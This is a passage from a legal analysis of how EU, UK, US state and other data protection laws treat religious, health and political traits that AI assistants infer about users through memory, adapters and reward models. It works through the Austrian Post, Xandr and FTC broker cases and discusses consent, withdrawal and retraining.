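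Xandr had three weeks to appeal (Chen, 2026, *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million*). Microsoft told the broadcaster NRK that it was reviewing the decision and that the breaches might predate its purchase of Xandr (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026, *Norveç, kişisel verileri izinsiz paylaşan Microsoft'un reklam platformu Xandr'e para cezası verdi*). They do predate it, since the investigation covered the period to April 2020 and Microsoft bought the company in June 2022. News outlets had not reported an appeal by early December 2026, but Xandr may have filed one, so the fine may not be final.

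### Austrian Post and the politics of a whole population

Grindr and Xandr held data about each person's own behaviour, specifically their use of the app. The Austrian postal company, Österreichische Post, went further by assigning people political leanings based on how similar people had answered a survey. Its case is the closest precedent for a model that treats a user according to a group's preferences.

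*TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (2021), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), describes how a company that sold addresses for targeted marketing estimated people's interest in party advertising. From 2017, polling institutes ran anonymous surveys on people's age, education, income, place of residence and interest in election advertising. The company used the demographic data to form marketing groups. For each group, it used the polls and regional election results to calculate how likely a member was to be interested in advertising from each of five parties. It then placed named individuals in the groups and gave them their group's values, on a four-step scale from "very low" to "very high". It did this for the entire Austrian population without asking anyone for consent.

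The method was bound to mislabel many people. If 60% of a group wanted advertising from a party and the company marked every member "high", it would be wrong about 40% of them. The company denied that such figures were personal data, and Austrian case law had not settled whether Article 9 could cover an estimate based on group averages rather than on anything the person had done.

The Supreme Administrative Court readily accepted that the party estimates were personal data. A statement of probability about a named person is information about that person, even if it is wrong or derived from statistics. The lower court, the Federal Administrative Court, had reached the same result with a test the Court of Justice used in 2017. Under that test, information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect. The estimates met all three conditions because they made a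 claim about a named person, were used to avoid wasted advertising, and determined who received the advertising. A user's preference vector would also pass this test.

In applying Article 9, the lower court focused on the risk that a merely presumed political opinion could expose someone to the harms the Article is meant to prevent, such as discrimination for supposed closeness to a party. The court also addressed the objection that interest in a party's advertising is different from support for the party. Each person had a value for several parties, and someone comparing the high and low values could conclude which party the person favoured, might vote for or rejected. The court therefore held that the estimates revealed political opinions and that no exception applied, including one the company based on Austria's trade law. On 14 December 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court dismissed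 the company's appeal and left the resulting ban in place, eight months before the Court of Justice ruled in the Lithuanian case that deductions can count as special-category data.

Austria's data protection authority fined Austrian Post €18 million in October 2019, but the Federal Administrative Court set the fine aside in November 2020 because the authority had not attributed the breach to any natural person within the company. The Court of Justice later rejected that requirement in another case. According to the compliance consultancy 2B Advice's *Data protection violations in direct marketing* (2025), the Federal Administrative Court then confirmed the breach of Article 9 and set the fine at €16 million. Besides political profiling, the fine covered the company's use of parcel deliveries and mail-forwarding orders to predict how often people received parcels and whether they were likely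 to move house, as well as its inadequate assessment of the risks of its processing. Enforcement Tracker's *Austrian Post* lists a separate €9.5 million fine from 2021 for how the company handled data protection requests.

### From party affinity to group-conditioned models

A developer could build a group-conditioned model in almost the same steps used to produce the Austrian party estimates. It could survey anonymous volunteers about the answers they prefer, train a reward model for each demographic group, and assign users to groups by age, language and district. The Austrian ban covered processing party estimates for address trading and direct marketing without people's consent. It did not forbid conducting the surveys or calculating averages. On this reasoning, a developer may train a model on the preferences of a religious group if it obtained the training data lawfully, but difficulty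 arises when it decides which users belong to that group.

Suppose the assistant company finds that 30% of users in one district observe the fast, compared with 4% of all users, and marks every account in the district "likely to fast". Seven in ten of those labels would be wrong. Under the Austrian approach, the labels would still be special-category data, because the company has recorded a presumed religious practice for each identifiable user. Users who don't fast would also have a religious label, despite giving no one reason to apply it.

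Austrian Post also helps with the question of how probable an inference has to be, which the Court of Justice left open. In the earlier example, a user who once chose an answer that respected fasting had a 25% probability of fasting herself, which may be too low for the choice itself to reveal her religion. But if the company calculates that figure and stores it in her profile, it has made a statement about her religion, much as Austrian Post did about people's politics. A developer is therefore in a weaker position once it turns raw choices into an explicit score.

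Unlabelled groups are harder to assess because a clustering algorithm might put the fasting users in "group 17" without anybody knowing what they have in common. The Austrian company labelled its estimates with party names, so the courts did not have to consider this. Still, the lower court found political opinion in a pattern of values across several parties, although no single value was a direct statement of opinion. If members of group 17 consistently prefer meals before dawn, avoid pork recipes and want prayer times in their travel plans, an observer could infer their religion in the same way.

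Austrian Post sold its estimates to other businesses, and Grindr sent its data to partners that could pass them on. An assistant that does not share its preference scores exposes the user to less danger, which affects how serious a breach is and the size of a fine. It less clearly affects whether Article 9 applies, given the Meta judgment and the Austrian court's focus on whether the data could cause harm.

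### Shopping baskets and page subjects

In Germany, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden ruled on 28 November 2025 that the contents of a shopping cart may be sensitive data under the GDPR. The Court of Justice had counted an order for medicine as health data in its pharmacy judgment, and PPC Land describes the Wiesbaden ruling as applying that judgment to payment records. It is a first-instance ruling, and much still depends on the facts of each case. But it applies the pharmacy reasoning to a wider kind of record, and a shopping cart is a reasonable comparison for a chat history. Most items in either are harmless on their own, but a few together can reveal a pregnancy or a religious diet.

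Advertisers also use topic labels like those a chat system might attach to conversations. Real-time bidding requests can include codes for the subject of the page a person is reading, and one widely used list has codes for depression, HIV, and religion and spirituality. In 2025, Datatilsynet acted against six websites whose tracking software sent visitors' data to other companies without a valid legal basis. CMS notes that the authority considered the cases particularly serious because some of the sites concerned children or sensitive subjects. A developer that tags each chat by topic, even just to measure what people use the assistant for, should expect the same scrutiny if the tag "religious fasting" appears beside an account number.

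### Decisions about chatbots

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has brought the best-known European cases against chatbot companies. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI over ChatGPT, and in 2025 it fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. In both cases, the Garante objected mainly that the company had not identified a proper legal basis for processing personal data, had not informed users adequately, and had no effective way to check their age. It also faulted OpenAI for failing to notify it of a data breach in March 2023. OpenAI said it would appeal, so the amount of its fine is not a reliable guide to the penalty for such violations.

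These objections rest mainly on duties that apply to all personal data, such as having a legal basis under Article 6 and informing people under Articles 12 and 13. They don't settle how Article 9 applies to a religion that a model has inferred, or to a preference stored in an adapter. The advertising cases remain the better guide to that question, even though a Replika user probably tells the chatbot more about her health and sex life than any advertising auction could reveal.

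Developers should also be careful not to take a regulator's silence as approval. In *Norway took 2,453 days on Xandr, then cut the fine*, Rijo (2026) counts almost seven years from the complaint against Xandr to the decision, including 1,702 days with no entry in the published chronology. The chronology lists only correspondence with the company, so staff may have been working on the case in those periods. Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, reduced the fine because of the delay, although the country's appeals board had already stopped granting such reductions. Rijo finds that privacy cases across Europe routinely take five to eight years. Staff shortages are part of the reason, and Datatilsynet has about 70 employees for the whole of Norway.

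At that pace, a complaint about a memory feature launched in 2026 might not produce a decision until the early 2030s. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times, along with any vectors and adapters that depended on it. In the Xandr case, Datatilsynet found that the company had deleted documentation while knowing it was under investigation, but technical evidence survived because the Consumer Council had commissioned tests of the app in 2019. To find out what a user's adapter revealed about her in 2026, an investigator would need the adapter's weights from that year and the model they were attached to. If the company routinely overwrites both, there might be nothing left to examine.

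## How the United Kingdom, the United States and other countries treat inferred traits

Under the EU judgments, data can be special-category data even if the company never meant to learn anything sensitive from them. Several other legal systems give more weight to the company's purpose, and Maryland limits what a user can consent to. A developer with users in London, Denver and Baltimore may therefore have to treat the same memory entry differently in each city.

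### The British test of intent

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including its list of special categories, when it left the EU. British courts may consider EU judgments made after 2020, including all the rulings on inference described earlier, but don't have to follow them. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), interprets the same words more narrowly than EU judges do.

According to the ICO's *What is special category data?*, information that clearly reveals something definite about a protected trait always counts as special category data, as when a record states that Mr X is married to Mr Y. If someone would have to infer or guess the trait, Article 9 applies when the company intends either to make an inference linked to a special category or to treat someone differently because of such an inference. The company's confidence in the inference makes no difference.

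The ICO gives an example close to the fasting case, in which a social network user posts that she is at a place of worship. The post alone is unlikely to be special-category data, because people visit such places for many reasons, but that changes if the platform infers her religion from it or uses it to choose her advertisements.

Until April 2024 the guidance also depended on probability. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Publishes New Guidance on Special Category Data* says the earlier version covered anything a company could infer with "a reasonable degree of certainty" but not an educated guess, and predicts that the two would be hard to tell apart. The ICO maintains that its underlying policy has not changed, but the change in guidance could still matter to a developer. In the earlier calculation, a user who chose a fast-respecting answer three times had a more than 95% probability of fasting,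 which would probably have met the old standard. Under the current one, a company that only stores those choices can argue that it has no special-category data until it intends to draw that inference.

The British test is harder to apply to a learned vector. The company may never intend to infer religion, but it uses the vector to treat users differently, and for this user the difference reflects her religious fast. If nobody has checked what the vector encodes, the company can plausibly deny any intention concerning religion. That denial is much weaker once its engineers have tested the vector and found that it encodes the fast. The test therefore gives a company some reason not to check, which is an odd incentive for a privacy rule. The guidance is also only the regulator's interpretation, and a court could prefer the EU's.

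The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not change this test. Its data protection provisions are now all in force, according to the ICO's *Special category data*. The Act lets ministers add new special categories by regulation. It also relaxes the rules on fully automated decisions with serious effects, but much less for decisions based on special-category data. For those, the company needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority.

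The ICO's draft guidance from March 2026, *When can we use special category data in our ADM?*, applies these restrictions even when a decision uses only a small amount of special-category data, including inferred data. It also addresses companies that make predictions about "affinity groups" and then link a group to a particular person. Data protection law applies both when the company trains such a system on people's data and when it uses the results on people outside the training set. Studying only groups therefore doesn't exempt the developer of a group-conditioned model.

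In the UK, valid explicit consent satisfies Article 9, but the company must still follow the general rules on fairness and minimisation. Without consent or another listed condition, the company must stop processing the data. The ICO's *What are the rules on special category data?* says that "it doesn't matter how good your reason for processing might be."

### Inferences in California and Colorado

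The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so the closest equivalents to Article 9 are state laws. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them "to create a profile about a consumer". In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that this includes inferences a business generates internally, and that the business must disclose them to consumers who ask. A Californian could therefore ask an assistant's developer for the entry "User is Muslim" even though she never supplied that information.

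California also has a narrower class of sensitive personal information, which includes information that reveals religious or philosophical beliefs, racial or ethnic origin, or union membership, and information that a business collects and analyses about health or sexual orientation. A business can use this information without advance consent from adults, but a consumer can tell it to limit that use, broadly to what an average consumer would reasonably expect from the service she requested. This right does not cover sensitive information that a business handles "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer". The business's purpose therefore matters, as it does in Britain, but in California it determines whether the user can object rather than whether the company needs permission.

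Two recent changes are relevant to AI. Since January 2025, the statute has recognised that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. That wording could cover an adapter that makes an assistant disclose that a user is fasting, a situation the EU judgments have not yet addressed. Since January 2026, state regulations have also required businesses to assess the risks of processing sensitive personal information.

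Colorado requires consent to process sensitive data, including some inferred traits. Its privacy act covers personal data "revealing" religious beliefs, health conditions, sexual orientation and several other traits. The attorney general's rules extend this to what they call sensitive data inferences, which a company makes from personal data and which are "used to indicate" one of the listed traits. In the rules' example, location data become sensitive when a company uses them to infer that someone visited a mosque and, from that, the person's religion. The Colorado Department of Law's *Proposed Amendments to CPA Rules* (2025) kept the extension to inferences.

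Under Colorado's *Duty Regarding Sensitive Data*, 4 Colo. Code Regs. § 904-3-6.10, a company does not need consent for an inference about someone over 13 if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer from the context and the company meets the rule's other conditions. It must permanently delete the inference within 24 hours of collection or when the processing ends, whichever comes first. It may not share the inference with anyone, including contractors that process data on its behalf, or use it for any purpose except the one it disclosed.

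An assistant could conceivably use this exemption to infer that a user is fasting, answer her question about tablets and delete the inference the same day. The exemption does not cover a persistent memory or a user vector that carries the inference into next week's conversations. The ban on sharing is another obstacle, because a company that runs its model on a cloud provider's computers normally sends the data to a contractor.

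### Health inferences in Washington

Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers only health, but it describes inference more fully than the other state laws do. Its definition of consumer health data includes information a company derives from non-health data to associate a person with a health condition or another listed kind of health information. This includes "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data by any means, including algorithms or machine learning". In the state attorney general's example, a retailer gives shoppers a pregnancy prediction score based on their purchases, and the score is health data even though the list of purchases may not be.

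That definition, much like Colorado's, depends on what the company does with ordinary data. A company may collect consumer health data only with consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide a product or service the consumer has requested. A user who asks a chat assistant when to take a named medicine has requested an answer that depends on the medicine's name, so the company has a good argument under the second option for processing her question without asking for consent. Its argument is much weaker for keeping the medicine in her profile or training the next model on her message.

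Washington's act does not protect religion. The inferred trait "observes a daytime fast" is not health data merely because the fast affects when someone eats, although it could become health data if the company used it to predict a medical condition. The act also lets individuals sue under the state's consumer protection law, so enforcement does not depend only on a regulator.

### Maryland's limit on consent

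In all the systems described so far, a company can usually process sensitive data if it obtains good enough consent. The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act instead permits a company to collect or process such data only where this is "strictly necessary" for a particular product or service the consumer has requested. Manatt's *Now in Effect* notes that this limit holds regardless of consent. The act took effect in October 2025 but applies only to processing from April 2026 onwards, according to CCIA's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act Summary* (2024).

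Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act counts religious beliefs, health diagnoses, sex life and sexual orientation as sensitive data, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The original definition did not expressly mention inferences. Usercentrics' *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act* reports that a 2026 amendment added inferred sensitive data. The amendment probably came from House Bill 711, a data privacy bill. BillSponsor's *Maryland House Bill 711* (2026) reports that the state Senate passed the bill on 13 April.

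Much will depend on how broadly a company can describe the product its customer requested. Suppose a user turns on a memory feature and tells it to remember that she is fasting so that it can plan her meals. Storing that fact looks strictly necessary for the service. It does not look necessary if the feature is off and she asks a single question about tablets. Training a future reward model on her conversation is harder still to justify, because the company can answer her without training on it. Adding a box marked "I agree to help improve the model" would not change that.

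Maryland's rule protects people from signing away data in forms they have not read. It could also prevent a religious user from knowingly donating her preferences so that the next model serves her community better. A company might argue that the donation scheme is itself a service she requested, but that stretches the meaning of "service". Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* predicts that enforcement by the state's attorney general will settle the scope of the strict provisions. The act clearly bans selling sensitive data, even with consent.

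The California, Colorado, Washington and Maryland laws do not list political opinions as sensitive. An assistant that infers a user's party and adjusts its answers is therefore handling special-category data in Europe, but that inference alone does not count as sensitive data in those four states.

### Federal orders against data brokers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, relies on its general power against unfair or deceptive business practices because it has no list of sensitive categories to enforce. In 2024 it used that power against four companies that traded in people's phone location data.

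InMarket sorted people into nearly 2,000 advertising groups, with labels such as "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy". Gravy Analytics used the places people visited to infer their religious views, political activities and medical decisions, and sold those inferences. The FTC alleged that selling them was itself an unfair practice, separate from the company's failure to verify that people had consented to the use of their location data. Mobilewalla gathered data from real-time advertising auctions and sorted people into groups, including one for pregnant women. X-Mode, since renamed Outlogic, supplied a research firm with data on people who had visited certain medical offices.

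All four companies settled. InMarket may no longer sell or license precise location data, or offer products that target people based on sensitive places they have visited. Gravy Analytics may not sell, disclose or use sensitive location data in any product, with limited exceptions for national security and law enforcement. Mobilewalla's order is the FTC's first to ban a company from collecting data in advertising auctions for any purpose other than taking part in them. Under the orders, sensitive places include clinics, places of worship and union offices.

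These orders concern location records rather than chats, and they bind only the companies named in them. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning. Still, the Gravy complaint indicates that the agency can treat an inference about religion as a harm in itself, even under a statute that doesn't mention religion. The orders against X-Mode and InMarket also required the companies to destroy products derived from the old location data unless they obtained consent or made the data anonymous or non-sensitive. If the FTC took the same approach to an AI developer, it might demand the deletion of user vectors, adapters or a reward model, along with the chats used to make them.

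### China, Brazil and India

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, defines sensitive personal information by the harm that could follow from its leak or misuse. The law names religious belief and medical health as examples, but the list is open. It doesn't expressly mention inferred traits, though an inferred religion could fit the definition because it exposes someone to much the same harm as a stated one. Article 28 requires a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and strict protection, so consent alone is not enough if the company does not need the data. Where a company does rely on consent, Article 29 requires that consent to be separate.

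Brazil's general data protection law has a list of sensitive data similar to the EU's, including religious conviction and political opinion. Article 11 also applies to any processing of personal data that reveals sensitive data and may cause the person harm. It therefore expressly covers inferences, but with a harm condition that Article 9 of the GDPR does not contain. A company can rely on specific, prominently presented consent or on one of several other listed grounds, which do not include legitimate interests. The EU and Brazil announced in January 2026 that each recognises the other's data protection as adequate, according to the Council of Europe's *50th Plenary Meeting Abridged Report* (2026).

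India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no special category. A user's religion has the same basic protection as her email address, and an inferred religion is personal data if it relates to her. Consent under the act covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. In an example from the statute, a telemedicine app asks for a patient's phone contacts. Even if she agrees, her consent does not cover them, because the app does not need them. India's rule is close to Maryland's, but it protects all personal data and relies on ordinary necessity. Rules published in November 2025 gave companies 18 months before the main duties apply.

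### The Council of Europe's draft guidelines

The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU, administers an older data protection treaty called Convention 108. The treaty's committee has been drafting guidelines on how the modernised version, Convention 108+, applies to language models.

The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), dated 12 May, are closer to the EU's judges than to the British regulator on intent. They warn that ordinary data can act as proxies for sensitive traits when a company combines and analyses them at scale, which may result in indirect processing of special categories "even where such information was not intentionally collected". They suggest safeguards including restrictions on inferential profiling. Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025), in *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)*,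 had already told the committee that a model may extract or generate sensitive information without the controller's awareness. If so, a test based on intent would miss some of the cases they raised.

A later draft of the Council of Europe's guidelines, dated 26 August, would have companies leave persistent memory off by default unless continuity serves a specified purpose and they have dealt with the risks. It would also have them find, correct and delete personal data in every layer of a system's memory, including stores of numerical vectors. PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026) describes these provisions and notes that the guidelines interpret the treaty without adding obligations.

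The draft was due to go to the committee's plenary on 18 to 20 November 2026, although the agenda set no specific date for adoption. Even if adopted, the text would have limited force for now, because Convention 108+ had 34 ratifications in June 2026, four short of the number it needs to take effect.

### The fasting users under three laws

Suppose one of the 4,000 fasting users lives in the United Kingdom, another in Colorado and a third in Maryland, and that each user's local law applies to the company. None has mentioned religion, but each has asked about meals before dawn and chosen several answers that respect a fast. The table covers only religion, because naming a medicine would add health data.

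| | United Kingdom | Colorado | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The company saves "User is Muslim"** | Special-category data, even if the guess is wrong | A sensitive data inference | Sensitive data under the reported 2026 amendment |
| **The company stores her choices and draws no conclusion** | Probably not covered unless it intends to infer her religion or treat her differently because of it | Probably not covered until it uses them to indicate her religion | Unclear, because the choices may already reveal her religion |
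| **She agrees to a lasting record of her fast** | Enough under Article 9 if her consent is explicit and valid | Enough if her consent is valid | Not enough unless the record is strictly necessary for a service she requested |

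## The case for asking users for explicit consent

Unless legislators change Article 9, explicit consent is the only exception that realistically covers a commercial assistant's everyday service in the EU. There is also a moral argument for requiring consent that doesn't depend on any one statute. On this view, an assistant should adapt to someone's religion, health or politics only if that person has knowingly asked for it. For example, it may plan meals around a user's fast once she has turned that on, but it may not infer that she fasts and change its answers without telling her.

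### Inferences that users never see

A user who types "I am fasting" knows she has told the company, but if the company deduces this from her questions about meals, she may never find out and so have no chance to object. She also rarely decides which facts from her own messages the company keeps. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella analysed 12,112 memory entries from 766 users and found that only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had requested them.

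About 65% of the entries held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. Garimella worries about the rest because a memory file is short, can outlast the chat it came from, and carries over into conversations on other subjects, which makes it easier to misuse than years of rambling chats. If an assistant's memory records that someone is trying to stop drinking, that fact could influence its product suggestions as well as its tone. Garimella raises this as something to study and does not report that it has happened. The percentages are approximate because a language model labelled the entries, and Garimella calls the analysis a first pass.

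Inferences are also hard to contest. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) calls them "economy class" personal data. The GDPR gives people rights to see, correct and delete their data and to object to its use, but a company can more easily invoke trade secrets and other interests against those rights when the data are inferences. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority about false information that ChatGPT had given about a person. According to the complaint, as described in *Generative AI and data protection* (Ruschemeier, 2025), OpenAI had neither corrected the information nor answered a request to say what data it had processed.

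Part of Wachter and Mittelstadt's criticism is now out of date. In 2019, lawyers disagreed about whether Article 9 covers sensitive inferences that are unintended or unreliable. Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that intent and reliability should not matter, and the Court of Justice later took much the same position in the Meta case. But this protection is of little use to people who don't know that an inference has been made about them.

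Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt propose a "right to reasonable inferences". It would cover inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and hard-to-verify inferences that a company uses for important decisions. Before drawing such inferences at scale, the company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for them, why the inferences are relevant to its purpose, and whether its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

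Afterwards, the person could challenge the result. A Bahá'í user whose profile read "User is Muslim" could state her actual religion and expect a correction. If the company had predicted that she would respond best to advice from religious authorities, no single fact would prove the prediction right or wrong, but she could dispute the evidence behind it. The company would have to consider her objection but could still disagree.

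Germany had a narrower rule of this kind for credit scoring from 2010, but it is no longer in force. It required scientifically sound methods and barred predictions based only on a person's address. The assistant company in the earlier example made that kind of prediction when it labeled a whole district "likely to fast".

Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's right, a company must justify its inferences, whereas under the consent view it must get the user's permission. They write that companies should never collect sensitive personal data without explicit consent, but they think the larger problem is what companies infer from data afterwards. A user can withhold consent to stop an accurate inference she does not want, but she may also agree to an unreliable one without understanding it, which a duty to justify inferences can stop. That duty would also remain useful as memory becomes a standard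 feature that users expect, because, as Wachter and Mittelstadt point out, a practice can become common without being justifiable.

### What valid consent would require of an assistant

The European Data Protection Board summarised its conditions for consent in *Consent under GDPR* (2026). These conditions amount to a fairly detailed design when applied to the fasting user.

The company has to name a specific purpose. The Board gives "improving user experience" as an example of a purpose that is too vague, and "personalization" is nearly as vague. A user would know what she was accepting if the request read "Remember that I observe a religious fast, and use this to adapt answers about food, medicine and travel." Before she answers, the company must also tell her who controls the data, what type of data it will use, and that she can withdraw her consent.

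Users need a separate choice for each purpose. Remembering the fast for her benefit is a different purpose from training future models on her chats. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a training chapter on EU law, gives the example of a company that adapts a model using past customer-support conversations. The company needs those customers' consent or another suitable basis for the new use. If the conversations reveal religion or health, it also needs an Article 9 exception.

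A user must be able to refuse consent without losing the service. In one of the Board's examples, a photo-editing app asks for the user's location and for consent to behavioural advertising. Editing a photo requires neither, so the app must still work for people who refuse. Likewise, an assistant would have to keep answering a user who does not want it to remember her fast, although it need not offer her a fasting calendar that can't work without that information. If she agrees to memory but refuses training, she should still be able to use memory. The group noyb has opposed "forced consent" since 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, when it filed complaints against Google, Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook.

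Consent also requires a clear act, so silence, a pre-ticked box or scrolling down a page doesn't count. The Board accepts an online form, an email or a button pressed during a phone call as explicit consent. Typing "yes" in reply to a clear question from the assistant should therefore be enough, but volunteering "I am fasting" is not.

The company must be able to prove all this, so it has to keep the wording she saw, her answer and the date. It cannot simply rely on consent that another company collected, as Xandr tried to do with Grindr's. A record that reads "agreed to storage of her Ramadan fast" could reveal her religion. The company could reduce that problem by offering every user the same setting for religious information and recording only whether each user turned it on.

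Finally, if she consented with one click, she should be able to withdraw about as easily.

The rules are harder on teenagers because, when an online service relies on consent, a parent must authorise it for anyone under 16. National law can lower that age to as little as 13. A 15-year-old who has privately changed religion might have to tell a parent to get answers suited to their new faith.

### How ChatGPT's controls compare

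ChatGPT meets some of these conditions. According to Popular Science, its memory is on by default. In June 2025, OpenAI gave free users a memory of recent chats. The Decoder (2025) reported that this feature turned on automatically for anyone who already had memory enabled, except in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where users saw a prompt first. OpenAI now says that controls can vary by region but doesn't list the defaults for each.

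ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users can turn memory off and still use the assistant. A separate switch, "Improve the model for everyone", controls whether OpenAI may train on a personal account's chats and remembered information. This keeps the two purposes, personalization and training, separate, as the Board requires.

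One switch in ChatGPT's memory controls covers both a user's preference for bullet points and her religious fast. She can delete an entry about the fast, but OpenAI's help page describes no setting that would let ChatGPT remember her programming language and never keep anything about religion.

Since July 2026, adults in the United States have been able to connect medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT. OpenAI promises in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) not to use those data, or conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or target advertising. But if a user types a diagnosis from those records into an ordinary chat, the general training setting applies.

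A memory feature that is on by default does not obtain consent under the Board's criteria, because the user has done nothing to agree. The European prompt comes closer, but it would obtain explicit consent for data on religion or health only if it told users that the feature covers such data.

### Traits revealed before anyone can ask

Critics of a consent rule point out that people mention sensitive traits in passing. When a user asks about taking her medication during Ramadan, the company has already processed information about her religion and health before it can ask for her consent. Asking at sign-up would fix the timing, but her consent would be barely specific because it would cover facts she had not yet thought of mentioning.

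Supporters can reply that answering her is different from keeping what she said. The company can use her message to answer her, then ask before it saves anything sensitive or trains on it. This is a good reply for memory and training, but it doesn't solve the strict legal problem of reading the first message. It also works less well for inferred traits. If the assistant asks, "Shall I remember that you are fasting?" and she never mentioned a fast, the company has already made the inference that the rule was supposed to prevent.

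Another possibility is to warn her before she sends the message. Dash and colleagues built a tool that alerts users when a message could lead an assistant to record something sensitive about them and suggests a different wording. They report that more than 94% of the reworded messages prevented this while keeping the user's intent. The fasting user might ask when to take a tablet if her two meals are at 4 a.m. and 9 p.m., which could also describe someone on an odd work schedule. This would protect her privacy and still get her useful timing for the tablet, but the assistant could not personalize its answers to her fast next week.

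### People who have not agreed

Garimella found that 703 entries, or 5.8%, identified real people other than the user, and that more than one user in four had at least one such entry. These entries included children's names and ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of former partners. Garimella argues that the GDPR has no clean way to deal with this. That is a little too pessimistic, because the GDPR's exemption for what a private person does within her own household does not cover a company that provides the means. In practice, though, a man whose daughter has mentioned his fast does not know there is an entry to delete.

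Supporters of consent can accept that the assistant may answer the daughter's question about her father's tablets but must then keep nothing about his religion or health unless he consents. This burdens carers the most, because they ask about the same relative every week and would have to repeat the facts each time. The father could give his own consent through a linked account, but that doesn't help if he has advanced dementia.

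Consent works even less well for the general model underneath the personalization. Ruschemeier points out that a developer that scrapes nearly the whole internet cannot rely on the consent of everyone whose data it collects. That leaves legitimate interests as the only plausible ground under Article 6, but Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests. A consent rule is therefore much easier to apply to a user's memory or adapter than to the underlying model.

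### Users who are tired of being asked

Many people click through prompts to get to a task, and requiring separate choices adds more prompts. An assistant that asked about memory, training and advertising separately for religion, health and politics would have to ask each user for nine decisions.

In September 2026, OpenAI changed the default for new health connections so that ChatGPT can use the data when relevant without asking each time. It still asks before sensitive actions, such as emailing a training plan based on the data. OpenAI explained that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen this setting. Those users may have chosen it after careful thought or because they were tired of being asked. New users who would rather be asked each time now have to find the setting and change it.

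The best reply is to make refusal the default. A user who closes the request without reading it then gets the ordinary answer about breakfast and dinner, which is inconvenient but creates no lasting record of her religion. The company can also ask only when someone has mentioned a fast and it is about to save that fact, so most of the other 96,000 users will never see the question. When it does ask, it can let her say what she wants from the assistant, which may guide the answers better than a religious label.

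This still leaves some people out: if only a tenth of the 4,000 fasting users agreed, 400 would get answers that fit and 3,600 would not, including some who would have liked them. A hurried "yes" also remains weak evidence of what someone wants, which is a reason to combine consent with Wachter and Mittelstadt's duty to justify inferences. That duty doesn't depend on how closely the user was paying attention.

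### Withdrawing after a model has learned

Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, but the company must stop the processing and generally erase data that it has no other legal ground to keep. How well it can do this depends on where the information about the fast is stored.

A stored profile is the easiest to deal with, but even that can take several steps. To remove a saved fact from ChatGPT, a user has to delete both the memory and the chat where she first shared it, along with any other copies in files or connected apps. Choosing "Don't mention this again" reduces references to the fact but does not delete its source. If she turns memory off but keeps her old chats, ChatGPT may create new memories from them when she turns memory back on. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. A user who shared the information in one sentence may have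 to search several places to remove it, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

The company can delete one user's adapter without changing the large model. But she would also lose everything else the adapter had learned, such as her preference for short answers, because usually no identifiable group of weights encodes only her fast. The company could train a new adapter on her remaining choices or, if its system generates adapters directly from a profile, correct the profile and generate another. Either way, it would need to check that the new adapter doesn't make the same inference from the remaining data, since choosing three answers that respected the fast was enough in the earlier example.

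A shared reward model's weights reflect every user's choices at once, so no separate part belongs to one user. The surest way to remove a user's influence is to retrain the model without their data. Researchers are working on methods that need less computation, called machine unlearning, but it is difficult to verify that such a method has removed all of the user's influence. Correcting a single answer doesn't solve the problem either. Ruschemeier contrasts search engines, which can delete a link, with language models, which generate new text each time and may repeat the error.

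Whether the law requires retraining depends largely on whether the model still contains personal data. *Data Protection and Large Language Models* treats that question as open. Ruschemeier argues that even storing a model counts as processing personal data if the data in it are not anonymous, which would make it hard for a company to keep using the model after a user withdraws consent.

A consent rule shrinks the pool of training data, so each person's choices make up a larger share of it. If everyone contributes equally, a fasting user supplies one part in 100,000 of the data for a model trained on all users, but one part in 400 for a model trained only on the fasting users who agreed. The second model is therefore more likely to retain something traceable to her. If she withdraws consent, the company could leave her data out of the next scheduled training run, but the current model would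 reflect her choices until then. The company should tell her this when it asks for her consent, because she cannot make an informed choice if she believes that withdrawing will undo the training.

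## The case for a rule that depends on the developer's purpose

No developer can get consent from everyone who has ever mentioned their faith or an illness on a public website. Some lawyers therefore argue that Article 9 should apply only when someone sets out to learn or use a sensitive trait, not whenever someone could deduce one. A company that trained a model on old forum posts would then face only the ordinary rules on personal data, while a company that sorted the same posters by religion would still need an exception under Article 9.

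The Court of Justice rejected a purpose-based reading of the current law in the Meta case, holding that a controller's intentions make no difference. Supporters of this approach have urged courts to accommodate AI under that law and urged legislators to change it.

### How much ordinary text reveals

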